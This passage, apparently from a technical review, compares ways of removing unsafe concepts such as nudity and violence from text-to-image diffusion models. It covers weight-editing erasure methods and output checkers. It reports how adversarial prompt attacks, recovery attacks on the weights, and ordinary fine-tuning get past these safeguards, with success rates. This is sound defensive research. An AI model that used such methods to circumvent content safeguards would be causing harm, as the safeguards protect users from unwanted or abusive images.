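$$L_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\bigl\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \bigl(\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t)]\bigr)\bigr\rVert^2\,\right]$$

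If the original model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 for the concept, then with $\eta = 1$ the target is $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$. After training, using the concept's name in a prompt steers the image away from the concept.

A frozen copy of the original model has to supply the target, because a model that supplied its own would undo its training. Once it had learned to predict −0.1 for the concept, its next target would be $0.2 - (-0.1 - 0.2) = 0.5$, the prediction that the training was meant to erase. The method also needs no collection of training images, because the model in training partly denoises an image from the concept's name and the frozen copy makes its two predictions on that image. Gandikota and colleagues repeat this process for 1,000 updates.

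ESD tunes different layers depending on the concept. To erase an artist's style, it tunes only the cross-attention layers (ESD-x), which bring the prompt into the picture, so the erasure is tied to the artist's name. Tuning the other layers to erase Van Gogh also removed traces of his style from pictures in the styles of other artists. That wider effect is useful for nudity, which often appears when the prompt doesn't mention it. ESD therefore erases nudity by tuning every layer except cross-attention (ESD-u). *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) disputes that nudity requires this. Its method greatly reduced nudity by tuning cross-attention alone, and the paper suggests that ESD's weaker results may come from the negative guidance it uses as a target.

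With $\eta = 1$, ESD-u cut the number of I2P images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134, a reduction of 83%. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, still produced 417. Raising $\eta$ to 10 increased the reduction to 92%, removing about half of what remained, but a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects fell by 34%, compared with 7% at $\eta = 1$.

Gandikota and colleagues also erased ten classes of object, one at a time. On average, the classifier's accuracy fell from 78% to 13% on the erased class and from 78% to 63% on the other nine. Some classes mostly remained. After they erased "church", the classifier still labelled 54% of the pictures as churches, down from 74%, because in some the model had removed only the crosses. They also state that users who have the weights cannot get around the erasure, but later work has shown that they can.

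### Overwriting one concept with another

ESD specifies what the model should avoid but not what it should draw instead. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced Concept Ablation, which specifies a replacement called the anchor concept. The anchor should be broader than the target or similar to it. For Grumpy Cat, a cat famous on the internet, the anchor could be "cat". The researchers had first tried to make the model worse at predicting noise in pictures of the target, but this damaged closely related concepts.

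The objective is to make the images for the target prompt $c$ follow the same distribution as the images that the original model makes for the anchor prompt $a$. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference between two distributions and is zero when they match:

$$\min_\theta\; D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P_{\theta_0}(x \mid a)\,\Vert\,P_\theta(x \mid c)\bigr)$$

In practice, this turns into a noise-matching loss like ESD's, with the model's prediction for the anchor as the target:

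$$L_{\text{CA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,w_t\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, a)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $w_t$ is the weight on step $t$, and training treats $\epsilon(z_t, a)$ as fixed. The model being trained can produce this target, because its prediction for an ordinary cat should hardly change. A second version, which *Unmasking the Veil* (2024) also gives, generates pictures of random cats, captions them with Grumpy Cat's name and continues ordinary training on those pairs.

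Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, needs no training. A cross-attention layer multiplies each token's vector by two matrices. The key matrix helps determine where in the picture the token has influence, and the value matrix determines what the token adds there. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculate new matrices directly. Let $W_0$ be one of the old matrices and $W$ its replacement. For each concept $c_i$ to erase there is a guide concept $g_i$ to take its place, and the $p_j$ are concepts to preserve. The new matrix minimises

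$$\sum_i \lVert W c_i - W_0\, g_i\rVert^2 + \sum_j \lVert W p_j - W_0\, p_j\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert W - W_0\rVert^2$$

The first sum redirects the erased concepts, and the second keeps the preserved ones where they were. The last term holds the whole matrix near its old value and, as *Empty SPACE* (2026) points out, guarantees that a solution exists. Setting the derivative to zero gives it in one step:

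$$W = \Bigl(\sum_i W_0\, g_i c_i^\top + \sum_j W_0\, p_j p_j^\top + \lambda W_0\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_i c_i c_i^\top + \sum_j p_j p_j^\top + \lambda I\Bigr)^{-1}$$

A toy example shows how related concepts interfere with each other. Suppose each word is a vector with two coordinates, and a single-row matrix, $W_0 = (10, 0)$, gives a score for how strongly the word evokes some visual feature. The word to erase, $c = (1, 0)$, scores 10. The guide, $g = (0, 1)$, scores 0, and a related harmless word, $p = (1, 1)$, scores 10. Let $\lambda = 1$.

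Without any preserved words, the formula gives $W = (5, 0)$. The erased word drops to 5, and so does the harmless one. With $p$ on the preserve list,

$$W = (20, 10)\begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = (6, 2)$$

The harmless word recovers to 8, but the erased word rises to 6, and the guide now scores 2 instead of 0. A smaller $\lambda$ would erase more and preserve $p$ better, but as $\lambda$ approaches zero, $W$ approaches $(0, 10)$ and the guide's score approaches the full 10. An edit can push a feature into a word that isn't on the preserve list, so the choice of that list matters a great deal.

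Choi and colleagues tested all these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts from three attacks (P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and MMA-Diffusion). They counted an image as unsafe if NudeNet found nudity with a score above 0.6. The CLIP score in the last column measures how well images match harmless prompts, so higher is better.

| Method | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
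| No protection | 85% | 66% | 95% | 31.1 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 91% | 68% | 95% | 30.8 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, max | 79% | 51% | 89% | 29.3 |
| Negative prompt | 34% | 18% | 45% | 30.5 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 3% | 6% | 16% | 30.9 |
| Concept Ablation | 64% | 42% | 57% | 31.6 |
| UCE | 30% | 12% | 36% | 30.1 |
| ESD | 15% | 30% | 24% | 31.4 |

The medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion halved the share of flagged images on ordinary user prompts, but here it gave no protection. Even the max setting did far worse than a negative prompt, although the two formulas are similar. A likely reason is that the negative prompt listed seven terms for nudity, whereas the standard description in Safe Latent Diffusion has twenty terms, from hate to vandalism. Concept Removal Guidance, the researchers' own method, did best, but they warn that attacks adapted to it may still succeed.

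### Training against an attacker

ESD looks fairly robust in the table, but other tests of it gave very different results. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack success rate of 88% for P4D against ESD, compared with 15% in Choi and colleagues' test, even though the model, the concept and the name of the attack are the same. The most plausible explanation is that one group tuned the attack to each protected model, while the other used existing prompts. *AEGIS* also reports that a model protected by ESD showed nudity for 20% of the unaltered test prompts, and for 76% after an attack with access to the model had altered them.

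ESD learns to suppress a concept under the name that it trains on, and an attacker looks for some other input with the same effect. AdvUnlearn, a method from 2024, includes that attacker in the training. In outline, the problem becomes a game between two players:

$$\min_\theta \Bigl[\max_{p}\; R(\theta, p) + \lambda\, D(\theta)\Bigr]$$

$R(\theta, p)$ measures how strongly a model with weights $\theta$ still produces the concept for an attacking input $p$, and $D(\theta)$ measures the damage to harmless pictures. The attacker finds the strongest input against the current weights, the defender changes the weights to suppress it, and the attacker searches again. Without $D(\theta)$, the defender could suppress the concept by ruining the model.

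*Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) describes AdvUnlearn as an extension of ESD that measures the damage to a set of retained concepts. In the original experiments, AdvUnlearn resisted attacks best when it changed the text encoder, which every prompt passes through, rather than the denoiser. Training is slow because it repeatedly simulates an attacker's search, and it prepares the model only for the kinds of input that this search can find.

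AEGIS keeps the simulated attacker and changes what the model learns in response. Li and colleagues found that the denoiser's predictions for "nudity" and "naked" were close together, while those for "sexual" and "erotic" lay further away. Erasing "nudity" with ESD changed the first two a lot and the others only a little. AEGIS therefore replaces the single chosen word in ESD's formula with a vector, which it adjusts during training until the vector sits near the centre of the whole group of related meanings.

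AEGIS also needs no set of retained concepts, because it limits damage by keeping the weights close to their original values. This can conflict with erasing. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the erasing loss and $g_r$ the gradient of the penalty for moving away from the original weights. When the two point in opposing directions, so that their dot product is negative, AEGIS uses

$$\hat g = g_e - \omega\,\frac{g_e \cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

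When $\omega = 1$, this removes exactly the part of the update that would move the weights further from their starting values. $\omega$ is small early in training so that erasure takes priority at first.

Li and colleagues compared methods for erasing nudity from the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Method | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% | 16.7 | 0.311 |
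| UCE | 94% | 80% | 17.1 | 0.309 |
| ESD | 88% | 73% | 18.2 | 0.302 |
| AdvUnlearn, in the denoiser | 80% | 65% | 19.3 | 0.290 |
| SalUn | 20% | 11% | 33.6 | 0.287 |
| AEGIS | 12% | 8% | 17.4 | 0.303 |

SalUn, which mainly changes the weights most relevant to the concept, blocks most attacks but degrades the images. AEGIS blocks more attacks and degrades the images less. The comparison puts AdvUnlearn at a disadvantage because Li and colleagues applied every method to the denoiser, while AdvUnlearn works best on a different part of the model.

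*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) changes only the text encoder and trains it against a different opponent, a small network called the discriminator. The training pairs prompts that contain the concept with anchor prompts that describe a similar scene without it, for instance with the person in a summer dress. The discriminator learns to distinguish the two kinds of prompt by their encoded tokens, while the text encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. If the encodings contain no information about the concept, the denoiser can't draw it. A second loss keeps the encodings of the anchor prompts close to what they were originally.

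They also prove a bound. Let $R_c$ be the probability that a concept prompt produces the concept, $R_a$ the same for an anchor prompt, and $d$ a measure of how well the best classifier can separate the two kinds of encoding:

$$R_c \le R_a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d$$

The quantity $d$ is twice the largest gap that any allowed classifier achieves between the share of concept prompts it flags and the share of anchor prompts it flags. If the best classifier flags 55% of concept prompts and 50% of anchor prompts, then $d = 0.1$. With $R_a = 1\%$, concept prompts can produce the concept at most 6% of the time. This guarantee covers only prompts drawn from the same distribution. Attackers choose their own prompts, so robustness to attacks still has to be tested.

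For nudity, 250 prompt pairs and 5 seconds of training were enough. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, TEA reduced the success rate of MMA-Diffusion prompts from 93% to 1% and that of P4D prompts from 86% to 2%. AdvUnlearn, applied to the text encoder, reduced these rates to 2% and 1%, but its CLIP score was 29.2, compared with 30.7 for TEA and 31.5 for the unprotected model. Their FID scores were similar, at 14.4 and 14.0. FID scores from this paper and *AEGIS* are not comparable because the groups calculate them differently. Farashah and colleagues also ran three attacks with full access to the model, and each succeeded less often against TEA than against any other method they compared. A service can rely on a modified encoder, but people who download the model can put the original one back.

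### Newer architectures

Most of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, and methods that depend on its components don't always work on other models. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, which uses flow matching. The problem is probably more with the published procedure than with the idea, since subtracting a concept direction does work on Stable Diffusion 3. Choi and colleagues reduced the success rate of P4D prompts on that model from 68% to 14% with a negative prompt and to 6% with their own method.

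UCE can edit any model whose cross-attention uses matrices of the kind shown above, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026). The Flux models have no cross-attention, so this doesn't apply to them. The same paper rules out another method, MACE, for autoregressive generators, which build a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence.

Text encoders have changed less than denoisers, which gives TEA an advantage. Farashah and colleagues trained TEA on the encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5-large, then loaded two of those encoders into FLUX.1-dev without further training.

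| Model | P4D prompts, before and after TEA | MMA-Diffusion prompts, before and after TEA |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 86% → 2% | 93% → 1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5-large | 47% → 11% | 43% → 5% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 59% → 13% | 68% → 12% |

The protection is weaker on the newer models. On FLUX.1-dev, 48% of the prompts from a third attack, Ring-A-Bell, still counted as successful. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the CLIP score fell from 32.3 to 31.1.

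### Damage and leftovers

Real concepts overlap in many more ways than the two words in the toy example for UCE, which shared a direction. Amara et al. (2025) tested over 100 concepts in *Erasing More than Intended?* and found that erasing one often distorted others that looked similar or had related meanings.

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) measured both the damage from erasing a concept and what survives. They took 79 everyday objects in 11 broader classes, such as vehicles and food, and combined each object with sizes, colours and materials. Each object has 64 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car", for a total of 5,056. They generated four images per prompt, or 20,224 for each image generator. To check what the images showed, they used CLIP and three models that answer questions about pictures.

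They compared six methods: UCE, ESD, AdvUnlearn, MACE, RECE and SPM. MACE adds small trained components to closed-form edits, RECE repeats UCE's kind of edit on whatever still brings the concept back, and SPM trains a small adapter. The table gives the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4, evaluated with CLIP.

| Method | Erased object or a variant of it still appears | Other objects still appear correctly | Attribute ends up on the wrong object | Vehicles still appear after erasing "vehicle" |
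|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 93% | 92% | 35% | 96% |
| UCE | 30% | 67% | 52% | 94% |
| RECE | 23% | 58% | 57% | 95% |
| MACE | 29% | 55% | 59% | 92% |
| SPM | 34% | 53% | 61% | 95% |
| ESD | 33% | 54% | 61% | 94% |
| AdvUnlearn | 25% | 55% | 60% | 93% |

Erasure worked best on the concept's plain name and its closest variants, and worked less well as prompts added more attributes. After erasing "bird", every method blocked the prompt "a bird", but "a red bird" still produced one. Erasure also damaged other concepts, especially those closely related to the erased one. For example, erasing "blue couch" left the models unable to draw a blue chair.

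The wrong-object column comes from prompts that mention the erased object alongside another one. In one example, the prompt asked for a bird next to a wooden bench. After the erasure, the model left out the bench but made the bird wooden.

The last column is the most worrying for anyone who wants to remove a broad category, since an operator who erases "weapon" presumably wants rifles to disappear too. All six methods stopped the model from drawing food when prompted with the word "food", but it still drew a large pizza on request. For 7 of the 11 classes, members of the class still appeared in at least 80% of the images under every method. (The paper's text counts six such classes in one place and eight in another.)

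Models still generated couches after all 63 variants of "couch" were erased in a single edit. Erasing the variants one after another worked much better, though models edited with some methods still produced couch-like objects. Sequential erasure requires a complete list of what falls under the concept, and each additional edit risks damaging the model. The benchmark contains only harmless objects, so its percentages may not hold for nudity or gore, where researchers have tuned their methods more carefully.

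### Saying what to remove

Every method above needs a description of the unwanted concept, whether as a negative prompt, a name or a set of example prompts. Famous people and cartoon characters are convenient targets because they usually have one name and a stable appearance, and the replacement is obvious. When Farashah and colleagues erased ten celebrities at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a face recogniser identified them in fewer than 1% of the images. It still identified 83% of the celebrities the researchers wanted to keep, down from 90% before the erasure.

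Violence, unlike Grumpy Cat, has no single name or appearance. It can be an act, an injury, a threat or the aftermath, and a knife can be a weapon or a kitchen tool. Choi and colleagues described violence to the model with five terms, for blood, bleeding, wounds, guns and weapons. This list also steers the model away from a museum's collection of muskets, yet it misses a strangling, which involves none of the five. Violence is also harder for methods that need an anchor, a concept to draw in place of the removed one, because "not violent" isn't a particular thing to draw. A cat can replace Grumpy Cat, but it is unclear what should replace a battle.

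In Choi and colleagues' tests with Ring-A-Bell prompts, a negative prompt left nudity in 17% to 21% of the images but violence in 63% to 76%. Their own method left nudity in 1% to 2% and violence in 25% to 30%. Part of the gap between nudity and violence may come from the detectors, since the tests used NudeNet for nudity and Q16, which tends to flag too much, for violence.

A vague description can also fail unnoticed, because a test that reuses its words will show success. The study by Saha and colleagues suggests a better check, which is to list the specific things the category should cover, such as a stabbing, a beating or a body after an explosion, and request each in several forms that the removal method was never given.

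## Choosing between checker and removal

The choice of safeguard depends first on who runs the model. The operator of a hosted model can keep an output checker running, but a downloaded model file includes only the safeguards built into its weights.

Zheng and colleagues base their case for weight editing on this difference. They cite figures from Civitai, a site for sharing open models and the pictures made with them, where the share of pictures flagged as not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Most of these pictures are presumably legal and made on purpose, so the figures reflect demand rather than a failure of safeguards. But they suggest that many people with a downloaded model would switch off a checker that blocked such pictures.

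*HOSE* (2026), a paper on concept removal, calls filters and checkers a necessary first line of defence but also "surface-level patches", because users can get past them with carefully chosen prompts or by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new pictures). The second reason is weak for a hosted service, since fine-tuning the generator doesn't change a checker that runs separately. Removing a concept by editing the model's weights is vulnerable to both carefully chosen prompts and fine-tuning.

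### Recovering an erased concept

In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) tested all seven removal methods they knew of at the time, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two guide generation and five edit the weights. The five include Forget-Me-Not, which weakens the cross-attention to a concept, and Selective Amnesia, which trains the model to forget one concept while continuing to train it on others. The attacker in these tests has the weights, some example pictures and a fair amount of computing power, and knows which removal method the defender used, but doesn't change the weights.

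The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased object, averaged over ten everyday objects. Without protection, the classifier recognised the object in 78% of the model's pictures.

| Method | After removal | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.2% | 60% |
| UCE | 3% | 59% |
| Concept Ablation | 0.04% | 45% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 4% | 45% |
| Selective Amnesia | 11% | 40% |
| Negative prompt | 29% | 76% |
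| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 23% | 80% |

Pham and colleagues tested whether such an attack might be teaching the model the concept afresh. They applied the same technique to concepts that were rare or missing in the training data, including a digit they had left out when training a small model on handwritten numbers. It worked much less well on these, so the erased concepts were probably still in the weights. The result also suggests that sufficiently thorough filtering of the training data is harder to undo than erasing a concept after training.

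Results for individual concepts differ widely from the averages. With Forget-Me-Not, the attack brought back parachutes in 93% of pictures and churches in none. Some of this resistance may be due to damage to the model, because *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) found that models that better resisted such attacks often did worse on unrelated concepts.

Later papers reached similar conclusions. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, found that information about erased concepts persists in the model. Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Revoking Amnesia*, argue from tests on FLUX.1-dev that erasure redirects generation away from a concept without deleting the model's information about it. This is not very surprising for ESD, whose training target is a direction away from the concept.

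Attacks like that of Pham and colleagues need access to the model's internals, which users of a hosted service don't have. Removal is therefore easiest to undo on downloadable models, where it is also the only safeguard that lasts. Removal does even less to prevent deliberate misuse if the unedited weights are public, as with Stable Diffusion 1.4, because anyone who wants the concept can download those instead. In that case, it mainly helps people who don't want pictures of the concept and might otherwise get them by accident.

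### Losing the protection by accident

Many users fine-tune a model to teach it a style or a face, and they can lose the protection without noticing. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, fine-tuned protected versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on three sets of anime-style pictures, after checking by hand that none showed overtly exposed body parts. They then gave the models a mix of explicit and suggestive prompts and measured the share of generated images that showed exposed body parts.

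They tested ESD and SDD. SDD trains the model to respond to the concept's name as if the prompt were empty. They applied each method both by changing all the weights it works on and by using LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and puts the changes in a small add-on.

| Removal | Before fine-tuning | After Pokémon pictures | After Naruto pictures | After Danbooru pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
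| None | 56.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% | 52.5% |
| ESD, full | 11.5% | 17.8% | 24.3% | 40.0% |
| ESD, LoRA | 4.5% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 25.3% |
| SDD, full | 4.3% | 14.8% | 21.8% | 37.8% |
| SDD, LoRA | 3.7% | 21.3% | 27.5% | 38.5% |
| ESD, Modular LoRA | 4.5% | 2.5% | 7.3% | 8.5% |
| SDD, Modular LoRA | 3.7% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.3% |

The unprotected model produced slightly less nudity after fine-tuning, so the protected models did not learn to draw it from the new pictures. Fine-tuning must have undone part of the removal. The effect was largest with the Danbooru pictures, which Kim and colleagues chose because they are close to the border between safe and unsafe. Nudity also returned before the model had learned the new style, so even a short fine-tuning run can bring it back.

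Still, even the worst of these models stayed below the unprotected one. But *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that after fine-tuning on harmless data, models protected by leading methods could become nearly as harmful as the original. Deliberately fine-tuning on the erased concept readily brings it back, as *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) found with an ordinary tool for personalising models.

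Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, also found that protection often broke down after harmless fine-tuning, including in models that used ESD, AdvUnlearn or RECE. For most of the more robust methods, fine-tuning with LoRA did less harm than fine-tuning the whole model. In the SDD rows above, which seem to contradict this, the removal was also a LoRA. When Kim and colleagues applied ESD to the full weights and then fine-tuned with LoRA, the share of images that a classifier flagged as unsafe hardly changed (9.2% before, 8.9% after). When both steps used LoRA, it rose from 3.9% to 20.0%.

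Alam and colleagues rank methods by a combined score that includes robustness to fine-tuning, calculated as $1/(1 + e^{\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the rise in harmfulness. A method whose harmfulness does not rise has $\Delta = 0$ and scores 0.5 for robustness, so a reader who expects it to score 1 will misjudge the ranking.

This also matters to hosted services that let customers fine-tune models. These services usually screen customers' training pictures, but screening doesn't help if harmless pictures are enough to weaken the removal. An output checker run on the fine-tuned model's images would still work.

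### Removal built to survive fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues' own remedy, Modular LoRA, is in the last two rows of the table. It trains the safety add-on and the customer's add-on separately, both on the original weights $W_0$, and combines them only when the model is used:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{safe}} + \Delta W_{\text{new}}$$

Because $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$ is absent while $\Delta W_{\text{new}}$ is being trained, the training can't adjust $\Delta W_{\text{new}}$ to cancel it. But whoever does the fine-tuning needs the unprotected weights and has to put the safety add-on back afterwards. A hosted fine-tuning service can do that, but a company that released a model in this form would give everyone the unprotected version. Kim and colleagues call the method an intermediate solution.

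ResAlign, the method of Li, Gu and colleagues, is meant for weights that other people will fine-tune. Let $H(\theta)$ be the harm loss of a model with weights $\theta$ (lower is safer), $D(\theta)$ the damage to harmless pictures, and $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ the weights after a simulated round of fine-tuning. ResAlign minimises

$$H(\theta) + \alpha D(\theta) + \beta\,\bigl[H(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - H(\theta)\bigr]$$

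The bracketed term is the harm that returns after fine-tuning. Collecting terms gives $(1-\beta)H(\theta) + \alpha D(\theta) + \beta H(\theta_{\text{FT}})$, so $\beta$ sets how much weight the fine-tuned model gets relative to the current one. Suppose model A has a harm loss of 1 now and 9 after fine-tuning, while model B has 3 and 4, and both do equal damage to harmless pictures. Training would favour A with $\beta = 0$ but B with $\beta = 0.8$, where the harm terms add up to $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 9 = 7.4$ for A and $0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 = 3.8$ for B.

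It is hard to calculate how a change in $\theta$ affects $\theta_{\text{FT}}$, because fine-tuning takes many steps. Li, Gu and colleagues approximate the whole process as a single optimisation problem, which lets them calculate its effect on the gradient directly. They also vary the simulated datasets, training methods and settings, so that the model resists more than one kind of fine-tuning. They report that ResAlign stayed safer than earlier methods, even when the fine-tuning data contained some harmful pictures.

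An earlier defence, *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*, pushes clean and harmful images further apart in the model's internal space to make the harmful ones harder to learn. Li, Gu and colleagues found that it helped only slightly and noticeably reduced image quality on harmless requests. *GIFT* (2025) also aims to protect models against malicious fine-tuning while keeping safe concepts intact.

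These methods make it harder to bring a removed concept back, and they do seem to help when fine-tuning would restore it by accident. It is much less clear that they would stop someone who has enough images and keeps trying.

### Espresso, a checker with two reference points

*Espresso* (Das, Duddu and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison of the two approaches. It tests an output checker built on CLIP, also called Espresso, against seven weight-editing methods and one earlier checker.

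Stable Diffusion's own checker compares an image only with unacceptable concepts, so an image passes if it moves far enough from them in any direction. Espresso also compares it with an acceptable concept. If $v$ is the image's vector, $u$ the vector of the unacceptable phrase and $a$ that of the acceptable one, Espresso calculates

$$p = \frac{e^{100\cos(v,u)}}{e^{100\cos(v,u)} + e^{100\cos(v,a)}}$$

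and blocks the image when $p$ is above 0.5, which happens whenever the image is closer to $u$ than to $a$. With similarities of 0.25 and 0.23, $p$ is about 0.88. To get past Espresso, an image has to end up closer to the acceptable phrase.

For a character or a celebrity, the acceptable concept is the broader category, such as "cat" for Grumpy Cat. For nudity and violence, it is an opposite. Das and colleagues tried several candidates before choosing "clean" for nudity and "peaceful" for violence. They rejected "clothed" because it led Espresso to block acceptable pictures with a little bare skin.

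They then fine-tune CLIP on ten prompts of each kind, with one picture per prompt. For characters and celebrities, this training pushes the unacceptable and acceptable texts apart. For opposites it also uses the pictures, pulling each one towards its own kind of text and away from the other. Training takes about 9 minutes on one graphics card. The check adds about 0.01% to the time needed to make a picture, so the extra computation that Li, Gu and colleagues list among the drawbacks of filters hardly matters here. (It would matter more with a large vision-language judge.)

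The table's first four columns of figures show how strongly the delivered images match the unwanted concept, using Das and colleagues' measure, where 0 is ideal. The attack is from Pham and colleagues, adapted for Espresso to take the checker into account. The last two columns show how well results for harmless prompts are preserved, where 1 is ideal. The Moderator method subtracts the weight changes associated with a concept.

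| Method | Nudity | Violence | Nudity, attacked | Violence, attacked | Harmless prompts, nudity version | Harmless prompts, violence version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ESD | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
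| UCE | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SDD | 0.57 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Moderator | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Espresso | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.59 |

Espresso did even better on nine characters and celebrities, scoring 0.10 or less without an attack and 0.02 or less with one. Moderator scored between 0.00 and 0.45 on those nine concepts under attack, while the other six weight-editing methods scored at least 0.63. This contradicts Das and colleagues' statement that the attack made all the weight-editing methods ineffective. The tradeoff was that Moderator scored only 0.46 to 0.86 on harmless prompts.

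Violence was Espresso's weak point. The score doubled under attack, and the score on harmless prompts was 0.59. Das and colleagues say that the harmless-prompt score fell in the first round of training. The concept's vagueness probably contributes, since the rule has to choose between "peaceful" and "violence" even for a picture of a kettle, which "peaceful" describes no better than "violence" does.

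The wording of the concept can matter as much as the training. With "Nemo" as the unacceptable concept, Espresso scored only 0.37 on harmless prompts, perhaps because Nemo is also the name of a ship's captain. With "Nemo fish", it scored 0.97 on a separate set of harmless prompts and still removed the character.

Das and colleagues also compared Espresso with the classifiers from *Unsafe Diffusion*. The last two columns give the misses under SneakyPrompt, an attack designed specifically against filters.

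| Category | Missed, *Unsafe Diffusion* | Missed, Espresso | False positives, *Unsafe Diffusion* | False positives, Espresso | Missed under attack, *Unsafe Diffusion* | Missed under attack, Espresso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 39% | 14% | 1% | 1% | 67% | 40% |
| Violence | 90% | 20% | 1% | 8% | 71% | 14% |
| Disturbing | 89% | 53% | 1% | 1% | 82% | 70% |
| Hateful | 100% | 42% | 1% | 6% | 48% | 15% |

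Espresso missed 40% of the nudity under this attack but scored a perfect 0.00 under the attack that defeated the weight-editing methods. It scored worse, 0.15, with no attack, which suggests that the second attack was a poor test of the checker. The most damaging attack on a removal method may not be the most damaging attack on a checker.

An 8% false positive rate would also be a serious problem. If 1 image in 1,000 is violent, Espresso would block about 100 harmless images for every violent one it caught. Running a separate check for each of the four categories would block about 15% of harmless images, if the errors were independent.

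### How far to trust the comparison

The main comparison scores images with a CLIP model of the type from which Das and colleagues built Espresso, using the same pairs of concepts. Espresso can therefore discard images that would score badly before they are evaluated, an advantage that none of the weight-editing methods has.

The pairs may also understate how well removal works. A model with nudity erased often draws a clothed person instead, and CLIP then classifies that person as closer to "nudity" or to "clean", though neither word fits. This could be why ESD still scores 0.62 for nudity here, although Gandikota and colleagues found that it cut the number of I2P images with exposed body parts by 83%.

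Das and colleagues also replace every blocked image with a standard picture before scoring. This is reasonable up to a point, because users would receive the replacement. But a wrongly blocked image then counts as much in Espresso's favour as a rightly blocked one. If the replacement picture scored low, a checker that blocked everything would do extremely well on the first four columns of the table.

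The miss rates in the comparison of the two checkers don't rely on the shared judge, but they do depend on which images count as unsafe. Das and colleagues describe the I2P prompts as unacceptable and don't mention labelling the resulting images. If they counted every image from the violence prompts as violent, some of the "misses" were correct decisions, because Schramowski and colleagues found that only 43% of such images were inappropriate. Espresso's 20% miss rate would then mean that it blocked 80% of the images, far more than it should have.

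The figures for harmless prompts are also inconsistent. If Espresso blocks 8% of harmless images for violence and leaves the rest unchanged, the average score should be at least about 0.92, not 0.59. Das and colleagues may have measured the score with Espresso's own fine-tuned CLIP, in which case part of the drop would come from changes to CLIP rather than from blocked images. The false positive rate is the more useful figure for an operator.

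The comparison does support a narrower conclusion. Pham and colleagues had already shown, with a different classifier, that their attack defeats removal, whereas a checker has the advantage of judging the image however the user obtained it. Adding a second reference point also seems to improve on Stable Diffusion's rule with little extra computation. Measuring the size of Espresso's lead would require a test with human-labelled images, or at least with a judge unrelated to CLIP.

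### Matching the safeguard to the situation

In image editing, the user supplies a picture as well as a prompt, so an unwanted concept can enter without anyone naming it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* uses inpainting, in which the model fills in a missing part of a picture, as one of its tests for traces of an erased concept. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the MMA-Diffusion attack bypassed safeguards in both editing and generation. A checker can inspect both the upload and the result, but one that represents the whole picture as a single vector may miss a small unsafe area in a large harmless scene.

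When an operator bans a new concept, training time is rarely the main obstacle. On the same graphics card, Das and colleagues needed about 15 seconds for UCE, 9 minutes for Espresso, an hour for Concept Ablation and just over two hours for ESD. Testing for side effects is likely to take longer, as the trouble with "Nemo" shows. Zheng and colleagues report that their method stays effective as the list of erased concepts grows, but no edit can change copies people have already downloaded.

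| Situation | Prompt filter | Output checker | Guidance-based removal | Weight editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
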